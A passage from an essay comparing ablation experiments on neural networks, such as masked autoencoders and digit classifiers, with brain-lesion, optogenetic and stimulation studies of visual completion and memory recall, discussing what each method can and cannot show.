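Fakhar and Hilgetag found the important self-connection only because they cut connections as well as removing neurons. A transformer has no separate connection between two heads, but a researcher can get a similar effect by changing what one head reads. If $r$ is the running total, $a$ is head A's contribution and $\bar a$ is its average, then head B receives $r - a + \bar a$ while every other component still receives $r$. This is an example of path patching, which Rushing and Nanda suggest using instead of replacing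 whole components because it disturbs the network less.

Cutting individual connections between heads could separate stages of completion that removing whole heads mixes together. If one head links the visible pieces of a contour and another fills in the gap, removing either may spoil the reconstruction. Cutting the connection between them would show whether the second head needs information directly from the first. The MAE decoder's eight layers of 16 heads have 7,168 possible connections from a head in one layer to a head in a later one, so testing each is feasible.

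Removing the direct connection from one attention head to another may make that connection look unimportant, because the same information can still reach the second head through other heads or the small networks between the two. Finding both routes would require ablating them together.

In a network that runs over several steps, a connection may also matter only at certain times. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) extended multi-part ablation to contributions that change over time. Researchers could apply this to the Kanizsa network by switching feedback off only during the first 20 steps, or only after the illusory square has appeared. If the square faded after the later switch-off, the network would need feedback to maintain the illusion as well as to start it.

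## How far the comparison with brain lesions holds

The reasoning behind network ablation comes from about two centuries of experiments on damaged brains. If an animal loses an ability when it loses part of its brain, the ability depended on that part, at least in that animal and on that test. Some of neuroscientists' cautions about this reasoning arise because living tissue is hard to cut, but others concern the reasoning itself and would apply even if every cut were perfect.

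### Lesion logic in networks

Meyes and colleagues tested whether training gives their digit classifier a layout like that of the sensory and motor cortex, where particular patches of tissue serve particular parts of the body. They trained 20 more copies from different random starting weights and removed each unit in the first hidden layer of each copy. On average, classifying the digits 1 and 4 depended heavily on a few units, while classifying 2 depended more evenly on all of them. But the pattern differed from copy to copy.

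Functions are located more consistently across brains than across deep networks. The primary visual cortex (V1) is at the back of the head in every monkey, so a surgeon can use a result from one animal to decide where to look in the next. But if one masked autoencoder (MAE) relies on a certain decoder head to complete contours, the head in the same position in another MAE may do something else.

Location also means less in a network than in a brain. The order of units in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so if a researcher shuffles them and moves their weights along with them, the output stays the same. Meyes and colleagues conclude that information is "locally represented in specific areas of the network", but a fully connected layer has no areas. However many units the recognition of a digit depends on, they aren't next to each other in any meaningful sense. The same is true of the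 heads within one layer of a transformer.

In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) studied a network that guided a robot's metal loop along a curved wire. They divided its second-to-last layer into ten groups of neighbouring neurons, zeroed one group at a time, and repeated this in five separately trained networks. The removals fell into six clusters according to how they changed the robot's movements, and they claim "clear localization of function" like that in the human brain. They acknowledge that their grouping "might be arbitrary", but expect neighbouring neurons to represent similar things because convolutions preserve the spatial layout of an image. That reasoning suits the network's early, convolutional layers, but the layer they ablated is fully connected, so the order of its neurons does not reflect that layout. Removing a group also shifted the robot's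 movement in one direction whatever the image showed, as would happen if zero ablation mainly removed the group's average output. Mean ablation would show whether anything else was lost.

### Damage that spreads and damage that heals

A surgeon who removes a brain region also cuts fibres that pass through it between other regions. An animal may then lose an ability because two intact regions can no longer communicate. This problem doesn't arise when a head is ablated in a transformer, because the residual stream carries other components' signals past it. Removing a whole layer from an older network like VGG would cause the problem, because VGG has no such bypass.

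Newer methods switch neurons off or on with light and leave the fibres intact, but they still miss some of their targets. In *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025) aimed shaped laser beams at chosen neurons in mouse V1. In later checks, 81.5 per cent of the targets matched an actual neuron, and 91.6 per cent of those neurons had responded, so the beams activated about three quarters of the intended cells. A researcher who zeroes one attention head always disables the intended head and can restore it afterwards.

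Damage also changes activity in regions that received signals from the missing part. *Performance in even a simple perceptual task* reports that mice did worse on a visual task when researchers silenced visual areas beyond V1. Because the silencing might have hurt performance only by disturbing V1, the researchers also recorded from V1, and concluded that the lost activity in the silenced areas was itself partly responsible. Ablating an early head in a network likewise changes the input to everything after it, but in a network a researcher can record every later component and hold any of them at its normal activity.

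A second brain lesion sometimes restores an ability lost after the first. In 1966, the neuroscientist James Sprague reported that cats blind on one side after a cortical lesion responded to objects there again once he also damaged a midbrain structure on the opposite side of the brain. Meyes and colleagues found a similar but milder effect in their digit network. Removing one unit raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 percentage points, and removing a different one alone raised it by 0.45, but removing both raised it by 5.16.

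The biggest practical difference is that brains relearn after damage. *Dissecting the circuit for blindsight* reports on two macaques that had learned to look towards a spot of light before surgeons removed V1 on one side. With bright targets, their performance recovered to about 90 per cent within about two months. With faint targets, they still looked to the right place less than 40 per cent of the time. Three macaques in *The posterior parietal cortex contributes to visuomotor processing for saccades* also had clear deficits immediately after the operation and could locate targets again within a few months. A researcher who tested one of these monkeys on the first day would conclude that it needed V1 for this task, but might conclude from a test with bright targets two months later that V1 hardly mattered.

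Networks can recover too, but only if someone retrains them. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from one of the two most important layers of VGG-19. Retraining with one pass through the training images brought accuracy back to within a percentage point of its original level (they counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses). They repeated the removal and retraining until about 80 per cent of the layer's filters were gone, and accuracy still recovered to within 4 points. An ablated network with fixed weights can't relearn between tests, although its remaining parts may compensate immediately through self-repair.

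### The dispute over localisation

In the 1920s, the American psychologist Karl Lashley removed different amounts of cortex from different parts of rats' brains and tested the rats in mazes. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), he reported that the impairment depended mainly on how much cortex he had removed and little on where. He concluded that, for this kind of learning, parts of the cortex could do the work of other parts. Critics replied that a rat in a maze uses sight, touch, smell and its sense of its own movement, so almost any removal takes away something useful and a larger one takes away more.

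The average loss from removing regions at random can't show whether a task depends on all of them or only a few. Suppose a brain has ten regions that contribute equally to a task. Removing any two lowers the score by 20 per cent. In another brain, only three of the ten regions matter, and each contributes a third. Removing two at random also lowers the score by 20 per cent on average, but the loss varies from one removal to the next. It is zero in 47 per cent of cases, a third in another 47 per cent, and two thirds in the rest.

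A researcher could easily test an MAE this way by removing hundreds of random sets of 16 decoder heads and measuring both the average damage and its spread. A wide spread would suggest that a few heads matter much more than the others, though heads that can replace each other would make the result harder to interpret.

Neuropsychologists later came to rely on double dissociation, in which one patient has lost the ability to do task X but can still do Y, and another has lost Y but can still do X. The first patient alone may only show that X is harder. Suppose both tasks draw on one resource, and X needs 70 per cent of it while Y needs 30. Damage that leaves half the resource prevents X and spares Y, but no amount of damage can prevent Y and spare X. A double dissociation therefore counts against a single shared resource. Many researchers went further and inferred that the brain has a separate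 mechanism for each task.

David Plaut showed in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) that it is unsafe to infer that a network has separate parts for two abilities because one lesion hurts the first more and another hurts the second more. He examined a network that pronounced words by way of their meanings and had no separate parts for concrete words, such as "table", and abstract ones, such as "truth". Yet damage to the connections from spelling to meaning hurt abstract words more, while severe damage to the "clean-up" connections, which pull a rough meaning towards an exact one, hurt concrete words more. Concrete words had richer meanings in the network and relied more on the clean-up.

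The two sites in Plaut's network did do different jobs, so the double dissociation correctly revealed a division of labour, but it would have misled anyone who named the sites after the words they affected. Plaut also found that the effects varied between lesions of the same size in the same place, so a single patient's striking deficits may partly reflect chance. John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in *Connectionist Modelling* (1995) that double dissociations in networks without specialised parts result largely from the networks' small size and tend to disappear in larger ones.

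The MAE results could be misread in the same way. Different heads mattered most for masked contours and for Kanizsa figures. If removing each set damaged only its own task, that would be evidence against one shared completion mechanism, but it wouldn't establish that one set is "for contours" and the other "for illusory figures". One set might carry fine position and the other brightness, with each task depending more on one of these. Researchers could at least check whether the result might arise by chance by removing many random sets of the same size and counting how often opposite patterns of damage appear.

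*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, raises a more basic objection. In their experiment, removing some transistors stopped only one of several games. They chose a chip that engineers already understood so that they could check the lesion results against its known design. Their lesions were exact and repeatable, and they could test every transistor. The results still didn't reveal what any transistor did, so better surgical tools would not have helped.

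The chip example may exaggerate the problem, because engineers designed the chip with little redundancy and "the game starts" is a very coarse measure of behaviour. Removing whole functional units, such as the circuit that adds numbers, and testing simple operations would reveal much more. An attention head is probably a more sensible unit to remove than a transistor, since it gathers information from particular positions and can specialise in training. But nobody knows whether heads are the right units for completion, and we don't have the full design of a trained MAE to check against.

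### Lesions, pulses and light in the visual cortex

Interventions on completion itself have mostly used illusory contours. In *Cue-Dependent Deficits in Grating Orientation Discrimination after V4 Lesions in Macaques* (1996), De Weerd, Desimone and Ungerleider tested two monkeys with damage to V4, a visual area some stages beyond V1. The damage affected one quarter of the visual field, so each monkey could serve as its own control. In that quarter, the monkeys had trouble judging the orientation of illusory contours formed by displaced gratings and of borders between textures. They did better with contours defined by brightness, colour or movement.

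Network researchers look for this kind of selective loss. Zhang and colleagues also cite lesion studies in which damage to higher visual cortex severely and permanently impaired the perception of illusory contours. The permanence is informative because monkeys can relearn to locate bright spots without V1. But a V4 lesion removes the area's own processing, its feedback to earlier areas and its output to later ones, so it can't show which of these the illusion depends on.

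Magnetic stimulation, which briefly disrupts a patch of cortex through the skull, adds information about timing. *Spatially selective responses to Kanizsa and occlusion stimuli in human visual cortex* describes experiments in which a pulse to the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a region that responds to objects, stopped people from seeing an illusory contour if it came shortly after the figure appeared. A pulse to early visual cortex had this effect only when it came later. One would expect this order if the LOC sends a signal back to early visual cortex. However, a late pulse would also interrupt connections within early visual cortex, and backward masking has the same weakness.

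Experiments in mice come closer to testing the feedback. Pak, Ryu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Top-Down Feedback Controls the Cortical Representation of Illusory Contours* that feedback governs how V1 responds to these figures. The dissertation *Contextual Modulation of Neural Responses in the Mouse Visual System* reports that using light to suppress the lateromedial area, a higher visual area, reduced V1's responses to Kanizsa-type contours.

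*Brightness illusions drive a neuronal response in the primary visual cortex* reports that silencing higher visual areas in mice reduced V1's response to moving, partly illusory gratings but not to real ones. The real gratings were an important control, because a general drop in V1 activity should have reduced both responses. V1 also responded later to the illusory gratings than to the real ones, as expected if the signal has to travel to a higher area and back.

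These results agree with those of Pang and colleagues, whose network lost its illusion when they set the feedback term to zero. The network experiment isolated the effect of feedback better, because Pang and colleagues turned off feedback and left the higher layers working, whereas silencing a higher area in a mouse stops everything that area does. The mouse experiments also measured activity in V1, not whether the animal still saw the contour, so they show that part of V1's response depends on higher areas but leave open whether perception depends on that response.

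### Switching illusory-contour neurons on

Shin and colleagues did the reverse experiment, activating neurons in V1 to test whether this alone would produce the response to an illusory contour. They first looked for neurons that respond to the contour and not to the shapes around it. They used two pictures that each contained an illusory bar, then swapped the lower halves to make two pictures with the same pieces but no bar. About 4.3 per cent of the neurons in V1's upper layers responded to one of the bar pictures but not to the others. They call these neurons "IC-encoders". They also identified "segment responders", which respond to the piece in one corner of the figure, whether or not the picture contains a bar.

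They then trained a classifier to tell from V1's activity which of the four pictures a mouse was looking at. With no picture on the screen, they activated an average of 18 IC-encoders and gave the classifier only the activity of neurons at a safe distance from the laser targets. It chose the matching bar picture about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When the mice were looking at real pictures, it was right only 48 per cent of the time. When they activated a slightly larger number of segment responders instead, the classifier did no better than guessing.

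A handful of neurons can produce much of V1's response to an illusory bar, probably through connections within V1. The experiment is like restoring a completion in a network by activation replacement. However, the mice could not report what they saw, so it shows that these neurons are sufficient to produce a pattern of activity but leaves open whether they are sufficient to produce an illusion.

Shin and colleagues also claim a double dissociation. They repeated the stimulation while recording from higher visual areas, and report that segment responders produced the matching pattern there but IC-encoders didn't. The median scores were almost identical, at 27.8 per cent for segment responders and 27.5 per cent for IC-encoders. Only the segment responders' score was significantly above chance (p = 0.046, compared with 0.35), but they were tested twice as often (22 tests against 11), and all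 the tests came from two mice. This is very weak evidence that IC-encoders affect higher areas less than segment responders do, although there is good evidence that they spread the pattern within V1.

Shin and colleagues also report that IC-encoders are "essential" for reading the illusory bar from V1's activity. They zeroed the IC-encoders, about 30 of nearly 2,000 recorded neurons, in the input to the classifier. The classifier had tended to label pictures containing a real edge as the matching illusory picture, and this tendency disappeared. It remained when they instead zeroed the segment responders, which were more than twice as numerous. This shows which recorded neurons carry the information, but it isn't a lesion, because the IC-encoders were still working in the mouse. Silencing them during the illusion would test whether the rest of V1 depends on them.

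### Recalling a place from a single cue

Researchers have also intervened on completion in memory, where an animal recalls a whole from a part. Neurons in CA3, a part of the hippocampus, have many connections with one another, and theorists have long suspected that these let a few cues bring back a full memory. Nakazawa, Quirk and colleagues deleted the gene for the NMDA receptor from CA3 cells in adult mice without killing the cells, in *Requirement for Hippocampal CA3 NMDA Receptors in Associative Memory Recall* (2002). This receptor helps connections strengthen during learning.

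The mice learned to find a platform hidden under water by using landmarks around the pool. The review *A process analysis of the CA3 subregion of the hippocampus* reports that they did worse than normal mice when researchers removed some of the landmarks, but that their recall was unimpaired when all the landmarks were present. On its face, this is the ideal result, because completion was impaired while recall from full input remained intact.

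Mei, Li and colleagues (2011), in *NMDA Receptors Are Not Required for Pattern Completion During Associative Memory Recall*, pointed out that the mice had lacked the receptor during both learning and recall, so they might have formed weak memories that were good enough with four landmarks but not with one. To separate learning from recall, they bred mice that lost the receptor over about five days when a drug was added to their food, and gave the drug near the end of training. In one strain, about 90 per cent of CA3 cells lost the receptor, as did most of the rest of the hippocampus. These mice still searched in the right place when only one of the four landmarks remained. So did normal mice given a receptor-blocking drug just before the test, but mice given it during training failed to learn.

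The disagreement closely matches the difference between ablating a component and retraining without it. Nakazawa and colleagues removed the receptor before the mice learned the task and found that completion suffered, while Mei and colleagues removed it afterwards and found no effect. The results suggest that the receptor helps to store memories in a form that partial cues can later retrieve, but isn't needed to retrieve them. The review *The mechanisms for pattern completion and pattern separation in the hippocampus* describes a similar distinction in rats that had learned where to find two flavours of food. Blocking NMDA receptors before the test left recall intact, but blocking the receptors that carry most ordinary signals between neurons impaired it.

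Mei and colleagues' result isn't conclusive. They had only 10 to 14 mice in each genetic group, and 10 per cent of CA3 cells kept the receptor. Normal mice also did about as well with one landmark as with four, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a modest impairment. A mouse could perhaps swim towards a spot at a fixed distance from the remaining landmark without recalling the others, just as a network can name a cup from its handle without filling in the rest.

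Neither experiment involved removing CA3, so neither shows that the completion happens there. When other researchers damaged CA3, rats could still find a platform whose location they had learned beforehand.

### Illusory contours across a blind area

Damage to the retina removes input but leaves the visual cortex in place. De Stefani, Pinello and colleagues (2011), in *Illusory Contours over Pathological Retinal Scotomas*, tested three patients aged 12 to 18 who had lost central vision in both eyes. They placed four notched discs around the blind area so that the vertical sides of a Kanizsa rectangle would run across it. The angle of the notches made the sides bow inwards or outwards. The patients could tell the two shapes apart about as well as six people with normal sight.

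The patients might have judged the angles of the notches rather than the illusory contour. De Stefani and colleagues checked this by turning all the discs to face the same way, which destroys the illusion, and asking whether the notches were wider or narrower than a right angle. Two of the three patients could only guess. Their damaged sight was evidently too coarse for them to judge the angles directly, though it was good enough to support the illusion.

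This is a strong control, but it doesn't completely rule out a judgement based on how two facing notches relate to each other, because rotating the discs disrupts that relation too. The third patient could judge the notches about as well as the control participants. The blind area in her right eye was smaller than the gap between the discs, and she viewed them with both eyes, so parts of the illusory sides may have fallen on working retina. The close match with the control participants is weaker evidence than it seems, because with so few people even a fairly large difference could fail to reach significance.

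De Stefani and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study that found no sign of illusory contours crossing the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They suggest that after retinal damage, cortical neurons that have lost their input start responding to signals from the surrounding area, though they acknowledge that other studies have not always found such reorganisation. If they are right, the patients' completion developed partly after the injury. An MAE with fixed weights can't adapt to a masked patch in this way.

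Retinal damage is therefore more like masking than ablation. It shows that a contour can form without local input, but it can't show which part of the brain forms it. Raman and Sarkar's model of the blind spot has the same limit.

### What recordings can add

Most evidence about completion in brains comes from recordings, which show that an area is active during completion but not that completion needs it. *Amodal completion instead of predictive coding can explain activity suppression* cites findings that V2, the area after V1, responds to illusory contours earlier and more reliably than V1. This is consistent with feedback from V2 to V1, but V1's later signal could also come from another area. *Serial versus parallel processing in mid-level vision* describes recordings from monkeys in which V4 neurons responded to the surface of an illusory figure at least as early as to its edges. This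 counts against a strict sequence in which the brain completes the outline before filling in the surface, whether or not V4 is necessary for either step.

Nearly all the evidence on how the brain handles objects partly hidden behind others comes from recordings. Thielen, Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, found that the LOC responds much the same way whether or not an object is partly covered, while the role of V1 and V2 remains unclear. But a region that recognised the object from its visible part alone, without filling in the rest, would also respond this way. Network researchers face the same ambiguity when they compare activity for whole and partial figures, but they can then ablate the component concerned.

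### What full access changes

Full access to a network removes most of the problems that come from working on living tissue. A researcher can disable a component exactly, restore it, and test the intact and damaged networks on the same picture, which makes the network a more complete control for itself than a monkey can be. The network doesn't relearn after the damage unless the researcher allows it. The researcher can also switch a component off before training, after training or halfway through a single run, whereas Mei and colleagues needed a specially bred strain of mice and five days of medicated food to study a component at different stages.

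Inferring what a component does from the effects of a lesion is difficult even with full access to the system. Jonas and Kording had full access to their chip and still couldn't tell what its parts did from which games stopped when they disabled them. Plaut could inspect every connection in his network, but a double dissociation would still have suggested the wrong labels. With access, though, researchers can follow up each lesion by recording what the component receives and sends, then changing that specific signal.

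Another difficulty is that an attention head may never output zero in normal use, so silencing it can put the rest of the network into a state that training did not prepare it for. A neuron in the brain, by contrast, often stops firing naturally, and other neurons have had a lifetime to adjust to this.
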